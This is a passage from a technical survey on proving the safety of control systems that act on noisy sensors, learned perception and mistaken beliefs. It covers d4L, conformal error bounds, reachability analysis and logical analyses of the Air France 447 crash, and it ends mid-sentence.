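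A second argument concerns properties of the form "some run reaches the goal". In the plain bounded-error model, the proof of such a property can rely on a convenient sensor error. For example, an aircraft at 1,050 feet can descend if the altimeter shows 1,140, so the proof succeeds even though a correct reading would rule out the descent. In the model with the two-sided bound, B covers every altitude within the bound, and the pilot at 1,050 feet doesn't descend.

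This advantage disappears once the model includes an explicit reading, because the person writing the proof can then choose the reading as well. The modeler must instead require that, for every reading, some action leads to the goal. The modeler can state this in plain dL for a single cycle, as [sense]⟨ctrl; plant⟩, but needs a logic of games for a loop, where readings and actions alternate any number of times.

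The third argument is that some accidents depend on what pilots concluded from their instruments. Martins and colleagues contrast d4L with control theory methods that treat sensor noise as a disturbance. Those methods can show that a system recovers from small errors, but they don't represent how an observation leads, through reasoning, to an action. The researchers hope that models that do could lead to better malfunction checklists. This argument is the best reason to develop d4L, but the published example doesn't test it, because the pilot in it only compares altitudes with a threshold.

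The logic also has limits that matter for such accidents:

- It has no probabilities. An altitude that is barely conceivable blocks a descent as firmly as a likely one.
- Each agent has a separate set of possible worlds, and beliefs can't refer to other beliefs. A model can include two pilots who disagree, but not one pilot's false belief about what the other is thinking.
- Learned programs can't contain loops or differential equations. The remembering pilot could use an assignment because constant speed makes the change in altitude easy to calculate, but many realistic motions have no such formula.

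For a controller that compares readings with a threshold, plain dL is the better choice because it gives the same result more simply. A stronger case for d4L would need a larger example in which the agent's reasoning matters. According to the CPS-VO page, the project had turned to verifying complete systems that observe, reason and act, but no extension of d4L seems to have been published by late 2026. Work on dL itself continues with *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026), which studies robustness for "some run" properties using only fragments of dL, which have no belief operators.

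### Programs that act on degrees of belief

Artificial intelligence researchers have developed a separate approach that does include probabilities. A belief program can check how likely the controller considers a statement to be true. The underlying theory gives each possible world a weight. As *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (2018) explains, the degree of belief in a statement is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, divided by the total weight of all worlds. The original theory could handle only finitely many values, and the 2018 work extends it to real-valued quantities such as distance.

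Correctness can be defined in several ways for such a program. *On Plans With Loops and Noise* (Belle, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to cut down a tree of unknown thickness by chopping and checking until it falls. Each chop has a 10 percent chance of failing. One of Belle's definitions counts the plan as correct if, from every starting state the robot considers possible, at least one run fells the tree. A weaker definition requires this only for starting states with enough total probability, so the plan can still be correct if there is a 20 percent chance that the tree is made of metal. Belle doesn't think that any one definition is best. Definitions that require only one good run are too weak for safety, because they don't rule out bad runs.

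A belief program can also be certain of something false. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) gives the example of a robot looking for coffee at position 2. The robot starts at position 0 but considers 0 and 1 equally likely, and each attempt to move one unit fails half the time. When the robot is one unit from the coffee, its sensor has a 10 percent chance of falsely detecting it, but the robot takes the sensor to be perfect. After one move and one check, there is a 5 percent chance that the robot is at position 1, has received a false signal, and is completely certain that it has reached the coffee, at which point the program stops.

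Liu and Lakemeyer's method can detect such cases because it keeps the robot's model of the sensor separate from the real sensor. It also allows beliefs about beliefs. But they proved that no algorithm can verify every belief program, even if the effect of each action doesn't depend on the current state. An algorithm can verify properties limited to a fixed number of steps, such as what happens in the first two, but this excludes safety over runs of any length.

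Proofs with invariants don't need a general algorithm. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2025) presents a language for belief programs, with proof rules for unbounded loops. Its example is a doctor treating a patient who has a 90 percent chance of having a disease. Each dose of medicine has a 25 percent chance of curing the disease, and a test after each dose is right 95 percent of the time. The program continues treatment until the probability that the patient is still sick is at most a chosen limit q.

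One dose lowers this probability from 90 to 67.5 percent. A negative test then lowers it to about 9.9 percent, while a positive test raises it to about 97.5 percent. With a limit of 10 percent, the program would discharge the patient after a negative first test. Gürtler and Kaminski proved that for any limit q, the probability of discharging a sick patient never exceeds q, however long the treatment lasts. This guarantee depends on the program's figures for the disease, the medicine and the test being correct.

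Their language also rules out controllers that read the true state. An ordinary "if" can test only variables that the program can observe. Without this restriction, a program that has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss could test the coin and always win. In d4L, a modeler can still write ?alt > 1 and give the pilot perfect information by mistake. But the new language covers only whole numbers and has no differential equations, so it can't describe an aircraft's continuous motion directly.

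### Adding probabilities to continuous motion

Kröger and Fränzle (2022), in *Bayesian Hybrid Automata*, combine probabilistic beliefs with continuous motion. In their main example, a car approaches a parked vehicle that may stick out into its lane. Oncoming traffic prevents it from swerving, so it has to pass if there is room and stop if there isn't. It measures the position of the parked vehicle at regular intervals, with random errors. They compare three standard ways to model this:

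- With exact readings, the car always makes the right decision. This is too optimistic.
- With a bounded error and a large enough safety margin, the car never collides, but it may wait forever behind a vehicle that it could pass. This is too pessimistic, because repeated measurements would eventually show that there is room.
- With random errors and decisions based only on the latest reading, each measurement has the same chance of wrongly showing a clear lane. If the lane is blocked, the car moves forward a little each time this happens and almost certainly collides in the end.

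The proposed solution is a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements. The precision of a measurement is one divided by its variance, and the precisions of independent measurements add. So if one measurement has a standard deviation of 20 centimeters, the average of 100 independent measurements like it has a standard deviation of 2 centimeters. The car drives on only if it calculates at least a 90 percent probability that the lane is clear. In 3,000 simulated runs with a blocked lane, the car soon stopped almost every time, and the probability of a collision leveled off at a low value instead of rising toward 100 percent.

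These results come from simulations, not proofs, and the improvement depends on the errors being independent. A sensor with a constant bias would make the car more and more certain of the wrong position. A bounded-error proof is more pessimistic, but it remains valid if the bias is within the bound.

Two numbers, the estimated position and its precision, describe the car's belief about the parked vehicle. Beliefs about something that makes its own decisions can be much more complicated. In Kröger and Fränzle's second example, two ships meet at a passing place, and one has to work out from noisy observations which way the other will turn. That ship's belief splits into two parts, one for a left turn and one for a right turn, which then move differently. In general, no fixed set of numbers can describe such a belief, so the model has to include probability distributions in its state. Existing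 verification methods for hybrid systems can't handle this, and Kröger and Fränzle leave the problem open.

Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by restricting the form of the belief. *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023) represents a robot's belief by an average and a measure of spread. Both follow a differential equation between observations and jump to new values at each observation. The method limits the robot's actions so that its belief stays within a safe set. Unlike d4L, it includes the continuous change of belief, but it computes the belief with an extended Kalman filter, which treats curved motion as approximately straight over short stretches. If that approximation is poor or the assumed sensor noise is too small, the robot can be outside the safe set while its belief is still inside.

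## Proofs for systems that see through learned perception

The models so far used an error bound that somebody could look up or measure. Suppose the small aircraft loses its altimeter and has to rely on a camera that points at the ground. A neural network, which is a program trained on examples, estimates the altitude from each image. The equations of motion and the form of the controller's test stay the same. The proof still needs a value for the error bound ε, but the camera doesn't have a specified one.

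### Why a camera has no error bound

A manufacturer can state a camera's resolution and how much its pixels flicker, but the error in an altitude estimated from the camera's images also depends on the network, its training images and what is in view. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position on a 1.8-unit track from a picture of the scene. With the car at one fixed point, the estimate was off by 0.01 units in a clean picture, and the error rose to 0.25, 0.46 and then 0.58 as the researchers added noise.

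To prove a bound, we would have to show that the network's error is small for every image the camera could deliver from each position, but nobody has defined that set of images. A grayscale picture of 400 by 600 pixels with 256 shades per pixel can take 256^240,000 forms, nearly all of which look like static. No formula separates these from the images that matter, such as the view from 950 feet over wheat, over snow, at dusk or through a smeared lens. If we instead allow every arrangement of pixels, we have to assume that the network could report any altitude, and we cannot show that any descent is safe.

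Some researchers model how the image forms. Geometric models of cameras and lidar are simple enough to analyze but miss effects such as reflected lidar rays, according to *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025). A second neural network can generate more realistic images, but then the proof depends on how closely those images resemble real ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) notes that size is also an obstacle, because perception networks have millions or billions of parameters and tools for proving properties of neural networks generally work only on networks of modest size.

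The usual way around all this is to leave the image out of the proof and write

y = g(x) + v

Here x is the true state, g(x) is the part of it that the network should report, such as the altitude, and v is the network's error, so the equation holds by definition. If v stays within ε, the bounded-error proof for the altimeter applies unchanged to the camera. The remaining problem is to find ε, or something weaker to replace it.

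This works when a network estimates a quantity, but when it detects whether there is an obstacle ahead, its mistakes have no size, so the model has to represent how often they happen.

### Perception error as an opponent

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents RoVer-CoRe, a method that computes whether perception errors within a fixed bound could cause a crash, without using probabilities. It assumes that an imaginary opponent chooses the error at every moment. The method treats the camera, the estimator and the controller as one system whose only inputs are these errors and outside disturbances such as wind.

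The computation starts from a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from danger and is zero or negative in a dangerous one. For the small aircraft, l is the altitude. The value V(x, t) is the lowest l that the opponent can force between time t and the end of the run. V equals l at the end, and the software works backward from there. At each step, the value of a state is the smaller of its own l and the lowest value among the states that the opponent can reach next. A state is safe if its value at the start is above zero.

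The original controller has a threshold of 1,000 feet, receives altitude readings with errors of up to 100 feet, and makes a decision exactly once a second. At 950 feet, the opponent can produce a reading of 1,040 feet, and the controller then descends to 50 feet below ground, so the value of 950 feet is at most −50. With two seconds left, 1,950 feet is also unsafe, because the first descent leads to 950 feet. With the repaired threshold of 1,100 feet, the opponent can't force a crash from any altitude above ground.

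In continuous time, the backward rule becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, a partial differential equation that software solves on a grid of states. The main difficulty is finding the worst error at each point. This problem has an exact solution if the controller is a short formula. For a neural controller, Lin and colleagues use a separate tool to bound its outputs, then assume the worst output within those bounds. This can classify safe states as unsafe, but never unsafe states as safe.

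Their main example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centerline and its heading error θ. The controller uses these estimates to set the turn rate to tan(−0.013p − 0.44θ). The aircraft fails if it gets 10 meters or more from the centerline within 20 seconds.

To get error bounds, the researchers ran the network on test images from the flight simulator X-Plane and chose bounds wide enough to cover a given share of the observed errors. An aircraft that starts on the centerline stays on the runway when the bounds cover up to 99.68 percent of the errors. At 99.7 percent, the opponent can drive it off. Each computation took two seconds or less, so the researchers could try many other pairs of constants in the controller's formula, and some of these were safe at 99.7 percent. Others failed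 because the controller reacted too strongly to the estimated distance and overcorrected when that estimate was wrong, or because it reacted too strongly to the estimated heading, which let the aircraft drift off the runway while appearing to be aligned with it.

The 99.68 percent figure is the share of test errors that fell within the bounds, not the probability of a safe run. If the network processed 10 images per second and its errors were independent, a 20-second run would have a 47 percent chance of including at least one error outside the bounds. One bad estimate would rarely push an aircraft off the runway, so this isn't the crash risk, which the method doesn't calculate. The method also covers only 20 seconds, whereas a proof with an invariant covers runs of any length.

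The second example is a rover based on Endurance, a NASA concept for long drives on the Moon, partly in the dark. The rover tracks its position by comparing successive camera images, and in poor light the error builds up. In the model, the bound on this error grows by 0.1 meters and 0.02 radians for every second since the rover last switched on its headlights. Switching them on resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

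For each state, RoVer-CoRe computes how long the rover can drive in the dark before the growing error could put it in a state where turning on the lights would no longer prevent a crash. A simple rule then switches on the lights just before that time runs out. The rule keeps the rover safe in the model and still lets it drive in the dark for long stretches.

Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from every point on the grid, with random errors. These runs missed many unsafe states, because random errors tend to cancel out, while a crash may require errors that all push in the same direction. On a simplified version of the task, NNV 2.0, an established verification tool, marked 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of states as unsafe that RoVer-CoRe did. A less precise method would therefore have rejected many safe designs, given the same error bounds.

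### Error bounds from calibration data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns recorded errors into a bound with a known failure rate. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

Suppose engineers make 99 test flights, pick one moment from each and compare the altitude estimated from the camera with the reading from an accurate laser instrument. They sort the 99 errors by size. If the next flight is like these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, from below the smallest to above the largest. So there is a 95 percent chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest. If the 95th smallest error is 80 feet, the controller can use ε = 80 feet and descend when the estimated altitude is above 1,080 feet.

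In general, with n errors and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The calculation requires exchangeability, meaning every order of the old and new errors is equally likely. Ninety-nine consecutive images from one flight wouldn't qualify, because they share the same light and ground.

A 5 percent failure rate for each estimate is far too high for a controller that makes 100 decisions per flight. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the decisions. The chance that at least one of 100 estimates breaks its bound is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the total stays within 5 percent if each estimate fails at most 0.05 percent of the time. The rank is then 0.9995(n + 1), which exceeds n when there are fewer than 1,999 flights, and the method gives no bound. With exactly 1,999 flights, the bound at each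 step is the largest error seen at that step, so a single unusual image can determine it. An hour of decisions at one per second would require 71,999 flights.

Engineers can avoid most of these flights by recording only the largest error in each one. With 99 flights, there is a 95 percent probability that the error in a new flight never exceeds the 95th smallest of these maxima. But one bound then has to cover the whole flight. If the camera is usually accurate to 20 feet but errs by 300 feet over water, and most flights cross a lake, the controller has to allow for about 300 feet everywhere.

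Geng and colleagues reduce this drawback by letting the bound vary with the state. They divide the possible states into regions, record the largest error of each run within each region, and compute a separate conformal bound for each region. The regions share the permitted 5 percent failure rate. With seven regions and equal shares, each bound may fail in about 0.71 percent of runs, and computing it requires at least 139 runs through its region.

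A genetic algorithm chooses the borders. It starts with random borders, keeps the better half, and combines and alters those to create new ones. Borders score higher if they give tight bounds, especially in regions that the system visits often and early in a run, because early uncertainty grows over the remaining steps. For each step, a tool called Verisig then computes a set that contains every state the system could be in if its errors stay within the bounds. If none of these sets contains a dangerous state, the run is safe with a probability of at least 95 percent.

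Geng and colleagues tested this on Mountain Car with blurred images. They used 500 of 4,000 simulated runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions, the widths of the computed sets added up to 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best result of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time. The bounds held from start to finish in 95.2 percent of test runs, against 94.2 percent for the earlier method. But the analysis took 256 hours instead of 48, because a set that straddles a border between regions has to be split and followed separately on each side. With only two regions, the total width was more than 9.

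The improvement was smaller for a model racing car that steers around a corner using lidar. The computed sets shrank from 2.469 to 2.456 square meters, and the verified distance from the walls rose from about 20 to 21 centimeters. This controller always steers fully left or fully right, so whenever the estimate is too uncertain to determine which, the analysis has to split into two branches. The researchers merged similar branches to keep the number manageable. Allowing 25 branches instead of 300 cut the computing time from 212 hours to 49, but it also reduced the verified distance to 9 centimeters.

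In several of the Mountain Car tests, the bounds held in only 94.7 percent of runs, slightly below the 95 percent target. The theorem allows this because its 95 percent is an average over all the calibration sets that a team might have recorded. Some sets happen to contain few large errors, which makes the bound too small. With 99 calibration errors, about one team in 40 would get a bound that covers less than 90 percent of future errors. More calibration data makes this rarer.

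### How often a detector misses

*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studies perception errors that have no magnitude, such as missed detections. In its example, a car with automatic emergency braking approaches a stationary obstacle and must stop more than 5 meters away. At each step, a network either detects the obstacle or misses it, and the car can brake only after a detection.

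They represent the car as an interval Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities instead of a single one. A model checker, a program that examines all the model's states, then computes the lowest and highest probabilities of stopping in time that these ranges allow.

The researchers derive the ranges from data by dividing the distance to the obstacle into bins, computing a confidence interval for the detection rate in each bin, and widening each interval to allow for changes within the bin.

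One of their test detectors follows a known formula and finds the obstacle 62 percent of the time at 30 meters and 38 percent at 40 meters. Suppose a single bin covers this range, and the detector succeeds on half of 1,000 images spread evenly across it. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 47 to 53 percent, which is correct for the average over the bin but wrong for a car at 31 meters or at 39. To correct this, the researchers fit a smooth curve to all the data, measure how much the curve changes across the bin, and widen the interval by that amount on both sides. Here the change is about 24 percentage points, so the interval becomes roughly 22 to 78 percent.

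Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer images. A 1-meter bin around 35 meters with 100 images has a confidence interval of 40 to 60 percent, which widening extends only to about 37 to 63 percent. The intervals also have to hold in all bins at once, so with 10 bins and a total risk of 5 percent, each interval needs 99.5 percent confidence, which makes it wider.

For a more realistic test, the team used the driving simulator CARLA and a widely used detector, YOLO11. They collected 181,000 images from 500 approaches at a constant 6 meters per second and built the model from these. They then ran the braking system on 500 approaches from 50 meters at 20 meters per second. The car crashed 330 times, so the true crash probability was probably between 62 and 70 percent. The full method's range was consistent with this for every bin width they tried. Without the widening, the range was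 right only for narrow bins. With plain averages and no confidence intervals, as in earlier work, it was never right.

So the method correctly described a very bad braking system. The resulting ranges are wide, especially for large bins, but an engineer can rely on them more than on a precise but wrong figure.

The guarantee depends on the fitted curve changing at least as much within each bin as the true detection rate does. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their case studies and leave a theoretical treatment to future work. The condition would fail if a detector suddenly lost the obstacle at one distance, for example where glare from a street lamp hits the lens, because a smooth curve would flatten the drop.

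The model also assumes that, given the current state, each detection is independent of earlier ones, but detections in consecutive images are correlated. If a detector finds obstacles 50 percent of the time and its misses are independent, it misses 10 times in a row about once in 1,000 approaches. A detector that always finds red cars and never finds gray ones has the same average detection rate if half of all cars are red and half are gray, but it misses 10 times in a row on half of all approaches. Engineers have to look at whole approaches to tell the two detectors apart, as conformal prediction does when it uses one maximum per run.

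### Different light, different roads

All of these figures apply to the conditions in which the data was collected. Watson and colleagues measured how much those conditions matter for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental network for steering aircraft along a taxiway. It estimated the heading correctly 91.25 percent of the time in bright images and 53.87 percent of the time in dark ones. They built a separate probabilistic model for each kind of light and computed the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centerline within 40 steps. They assumed at least a 90 percent chance that it starts on the line and pointing straight ahead.

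| Light during the 40 steps | Highest probability of straying |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Mixed at random, as in the full dataset | 30.7% |

A team that pooled its images would get the last figure, which is about 10 times too high for a sunny day and much too low for a night. With separate models, the team can restrict the system to daylight. Watson and colleagues also give a bound for trips on which nobody knows the order of conditions in advance. If, from any permitted start, the aircraft has a probability of at most ε of straying on one stretch and always ends that stretch in a permitted condition, its probability of straying over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. At 3 percent per stretch, the bound for 10 stretches is 26 percent. It covers only conditions that somebody has listed and photographed, so it wouldn't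 cover snow here.

Statisticians call a change between the recorded data and actual operation a distribution shift. No proof about the model alone can establish that there is no shift, because that assumption also involves the real system, its surroundings and the recorded data, as Li and colleagues point out.

One answer is to plan for a limited shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) does this for predictions of how other road users will move, which can go wrong when traffic density or visibility changes. It uses robust conformal prediction, which sets a larger error bound than the calibration data alone would require. In a simple version, engineers assume that no event becomes more than 2 percentage points more likely than it was in the calibration data. With 99 calibration errors, they use the 97th smallest as the bound instead of the 95th. Allowing for 5 points would require the 100th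 smallest, so 99 errors would not be enough to give any bound. The size of the permitted shift is an assumption, like ε for the altimeter.

### A controller that changes its own data

Calibration data can become outdated even if the weather stays the same, because the controller determines where the vehicle goes. If every calibration flight stayed above 3,000 feet, the measured errors give no information about how the camera performs at 1,100 feet, where the descent rule depends on it most.

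Using the new bound can also cause a shift. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a vehicle that first drives without a safety margin while engineers record the errors in its predictions of other road users. They compute a margin from these errors and add it to the controller. The vehicle now keeps a greater distance, and the others react by driving differently, so the recorded errors no longer apply. The proposed method looks for a margin that is still correct after everyone has reacted to it.

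*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem for errors in a learned model of the vehicle's own motion. The method changes the controller in stages and limits how much the error can grow from one stage to the next. It sets this limit by calculating how strongly the vehicle's path responds to a change in the controller.

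Geng and colleagues avoid the problem by recording their calibration runs with the same controller that they verify, so any later change to the controller requires new runs. Lin and colleagues used the same error bounds for every version of the taxiing controller they compared. That is reasonable only if the test images include enough of the positions that each version leads to, because the runway looks different from far off the centerline.

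### Average guarantees and individual states

A guarantee that a camera's error will stay within a bound on 95 percent of flights can be true and still give no protection in some conditions. Suppose 4 percent of flights take place in fog, and the error exceeds the bound on all of them but on no others. The bound then holds on 96 percent of flights, so the guarantee is met.

Dividing the states into regions helps when the difficult cases have their own region, because the bound there uses only runs that passed through it. But a rare bad spot within a region can still go undetected. More data can't produce a guarantee for every exact state, since any finite set of runs misses most of them. Such a guarantee also requires an assumption about how quickly errors can change between neighboring states. Cleaveland and colleagues make one when they fit a smooth curve to their detection rates.

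### Checking a perception model in a new place

Before using a verified system somewhere new, engineers can collect data there and test whether the old model still fits. Peper and colleagues combine this test with the original proof. They divide the states into tiles and use data from the first environment to compute, for each tile, a range for how often perception produces each possible estimate. A model checker then finds a lower limit on the probability that the system reaches its goal safely. They use data from the new environment to compute a probability distribution over the true frequencies there. The share of this distribution inside the old ranges is the confidence that the model still fits.

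Their first experiment simulates an agent that has only noisy estimates of where its goal is. On four new datasets from the original environment, the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In 10 environments where the estimates had a constant bias of 2.45 to 3 units, it was 0.00. The agent succeeded in every run in the original environment, in about half of the runs with the smallest of these biases, and in 2.5 percent with the largest. The researchers left out environments with smaller biases because they couldn't clearly classify them as familiar or new. The test reliably detects shifts that make the agent fail often, but the experiment doesn't show how it handles smaller ones.

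Each of these confidence figures is also a median over all tiles, so the confidence can be lower in up to half of them. The theorem behind the method requires the ranges to hold in every tile at once, so 0.78 isn't the probability that the safety proof carries over. The probability that all the ranges hold can't be higher than the confidence in the worst tile, and it can be much lower. If each of the experiment's 576 tiles independently had a confidence of 99 percent, the confidence for all of them together would be 0.3 percent. Peper and colleagues chose the median because a tile with little data gets a very low confidence even if nothing has changed, which makes the median useful as an alarm.

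### What is certain in the final claim

Part of each of these results follows with certainty from the model, and part depends on data or an assumption.

| Method | Certain | Probable | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | No error within the bound causes a failure before the time limit | Nothing | Real errors stay within the bound |
| Geng and colleagues | If errors stay within the bounds, the system stays in the computed sets | Errors stay within the bounds for a whole run | New runs resemble the calibration runs, with the same controller |
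| Cleaveland and colleagues | If the detection rates are in their ranges, so is the probability of stopping in time | The rates are in their ranges, and the car stops in time | Rates change no faster than the fitted curve, and each detection depends only on the current state |

The claim for the small aircraft might then be that, if this flight resembles the calibration flights, the aircraft stays above ground for 100 seconds with at least 95 percent probability. The step from "the error stays below 80 feet" to "the aircraft stays above ground" is as certain as it was with the altimeter, and the 95 percent applies only to the error. The crash risk may be far below 5 percent, because an error above 80 feet is harmless at most altitudes.

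The result for the braking car involves two probabilities. A team could be 95 percent confident that the car stops in time on at least 25 percent of approaches. The 95 percent reflects the chance that the team's images were misleading, and better data can raise it. Changing the 25 percent, which describes the car's performance, requires a better car. Multiplying the two numbers or quoting only the higher one would misrepresent the result.

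Even a valid 95 percent bound falls far short of aviation's limit for "hazardous" failures, which is one in 10 million per flight hour. Engineers would need at least 9,999,999 calibration flights to get a conformal bound with that failure rate for a one-hour flight. A few thousand runs can support a 95 or 99.9 percent bound. The remaining assurance has to come from other parts of the design, such as a controller that can tolerate an occasional bad estimate, a second sensor that fails for different reasons, or checks during operation.

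## Operators who act on mistaken beliefs

People can misjudge a situation even when most of their instruments work. A pilot may trust the wrong display, think an automatic function is on when it's off, or look for another aircraft in the wrong part of the sky. A safety proof that includes a pilot therefore needs assumptions about what the pilot might believe and how the pilot acts on those beliefs. Several researchers have based these assumptions on the crash of Air France Flight 447.

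### Air France 447

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit.

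The autopilot disconnected, so the copilot in the right seat had to fly by hand. The flight computers also switched from "normal law", which keeps the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection.

| Time after disconnection (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The flying pilot takes over and raises the nose |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law |
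| 0:31 | The left display shows a valid speed again |
| 0:46 | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds, and the flying pilot selects full thrust and raises the nose |
| 1:37 | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet. To recover from the stall, the flying pilot had to lower the nose. But whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings and the stall warning stopped. When he lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose, which silenced it.

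Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA thinks the flying pilot may have believed the aircraft was going too fast. He said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes. The noise of the air, an arrow on his display and the shaking of the aircraft could all have given him that impression. On the A330, that kind of shaking occurs only near a stall, but the copilots had learned in training to associate it with excessive speed too.

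The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but they did not display a message about it to the crew. The BEA lists the lack of a message among the factors behind the accident. It recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls at high altitude, which neither copilot had done, and asked regulators to consider requiring a cockpit display of the angle of attack.

### Whether the two pilots held opposite beliefs

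Platzer and Martins use this accident as the main motivation for d4L, a logic of belief-triggered controllers. They write that one pilot appears to have believed the aircraft was flying too fast and the other that it was stalling. Each then acted rationally on his own belief, and their actions canceled each other out.

The BEA's findings don't support this. Neither pilot identified the stall. The copilot who was not flying asked for a descent because he saw the aircraft climbing. When he briefly took control, he pushed his stick fully to the left. The flying pilot then took control back and held his stick fully to the left too. The clearest contradiction was between two of the flying pilot's own actions. He selected full thrust, which suits a stall, and raised the nose, which suits excessive speed.

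Platzer and Martins also say that neutral inputs would have kept the aircraft safe. The BEA agrees that the aircraft would have stayed almost level for a while if nobody had touched the stick. But the engines were producing too little thrust for level flight, and in alternate law the aircraft would eventually have slowed down and stalled unless the crew also corrected the thrust.

One confused pilot is harder to model than two confident ones. In d4L, a pilot who can't tell a stall from excessive speed considers both possible and believes neither, so a controller that requires a definite belief before acting takes neither action. But the pilot flying flight 447 took parts of both actions. The project poster *Knowledge-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* describes a simpler case study as a step toward modeling this accident, but no d4L model of the flight seems to have followed.

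### What an unsafe action reveals about a belief

Ahrenbach (2017), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, works in the opposite direction, inferring the belief from the action. The paper's Dynamic Agent Safety Logic gives each action a precondition for being possible and a safety precondition for being safe. For the small aircraft, descending is always possible but safe only above 1,000 feet.

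The logic makes these assumptions, among others:

- Whatever a pilot knows is true, but a belief can be false.
- A pilot who knows something also believes it.
- A pilot who believes something also believes that they know it.
- A pilot never believes both a statement and its opposite.
- A pilot performs an action only if they believe it is safe.

Suppose the pilot of the small aircraft starts a descent at 900 feet. Let s mean "the altitude is above 1,000 feet" and K mean "the pilot knows".

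1. The pilot descended, so the pilot believed s.
2. Since s was false, the pilot did not know it: ¬Ks.
3. The pilot believed s, and therefore also believed Ks.
4. The pilot therefore didn't believe ¬Ks, and so didn't know it either: ¬K¬Ks.

The pilot lacked a piece of information and was unaware of lacking it. Most logics of knowledge rule this out with the assumption that people who don't know something always know that they don't. Ahrenbach has to drop that assumption, because with it step 4 would imply that the pilot did know s, and every belief in the model would be true.

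Anyone who observes the action, including a flight computer, can draw the same conclusion. If the computer has the correct altitude, it can detect that the descent is unsafe, infer that the pilot is mistaken about the altitude and display a warning. Ahrenbach defines two goals for such a system. The weaker is for the pilot to know that they don't know whether the action is safe, which a blank altimeter would achieve. The stronger is for the pilot to know that the action is unsafe, which takes a message such as "below 1,000 feet". *Formal analysis of pilot error using agent safety logic*, a thesis on an earlier version of the logic, describes its own proposed remedy as "not fully explored".

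### The computer-checked derivation for flight 447

Ahrenbach applied the logic to flight 447 in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The model describes the moment just after the autopilot disconnected:

- **Actual state.** The aircraft is in alternate law. The left and standby instruments show a very low speed, and the right one shows cruising speed. (The flight recorder didn't store the right display, so this last reading is an assumption.)
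- **Action.** The pilot pulls the nose up hard.
- **Safety precondition.** The aircraft is in normal law, and all three instruments show cruising speed.

The actual state doesn't meet the safety precondition. A proof checked in Coq shows that the pilot didn't know whether the precondition held and was unaware of not knowing. Ahrenbach also proved this result for any action whose safety precondition is false.

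The derivation is valid, but its last assumption is doubtful for the real pilot, because it requires him to have believed the whole safety precondition, including that all three instruments showed cruising speed. He may have believed this when he first pulled back on the stick. But he pulled the nose up again after the other copilot had announced that the speeds were lost, and the BEA says both copilots shared this understanding. At that point, either he acted without believing that the precondition held, or he had a different idea of what was safe.

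A mistaken belief about the control law is more plausible. Ahrenbach calls it the only explanation for the nose-up inputs. The BEA also considers it possible that the pilot wasn't fully aware that the control law had changed, but it discusses other explanations, such as fear of excessive speed and trust in misleading guidance on his display. A Coq proof can't establish which explanation is correct, because the modeler supplies both the safety precondition and the assumption that pilots act only when they believe it holds.

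The proposed warning system would have told the pilot about the control law and the speeds, although his colleague had already called out both. The crew was also struggling with a list of messages that kept changing. A single clear message that the measured speeds disagreed would have been more useful, and both the logic and the BEA's findings support that change.

### Many beliefs fit the same actions

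*Catching cognitive biases in an erroneous decision making process* (Fouillard, Sabouret and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, which keeps every explanation that fits. It starts with what a pilot observed, wanted and did, and with rules the pilot presumably knew. If these contradict each other, the software looks for the smallest sets of beliefs, observations or rules that would remove the contradiction if the pilot had disregarded them.

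For example, suppose someone believes that it's cold, that it's raining, and that rain turns to snow in the cold, but sees no snow. Giving up any one of these three beliefs or the observation resolves the conflict, so the method never drops two at once here. Each choice leads to a different state of mind, and a series of choices makes a scenario.

Their model of flight 447 has four steps. Its rules say, for instance, that the alarm or the shaking means a stall, that acceleration means excessive speed, and that pulling the stick cures excessive speed. The aircraft can't be stalling and going too fast at once. The software found 903 scenarios, including this one:

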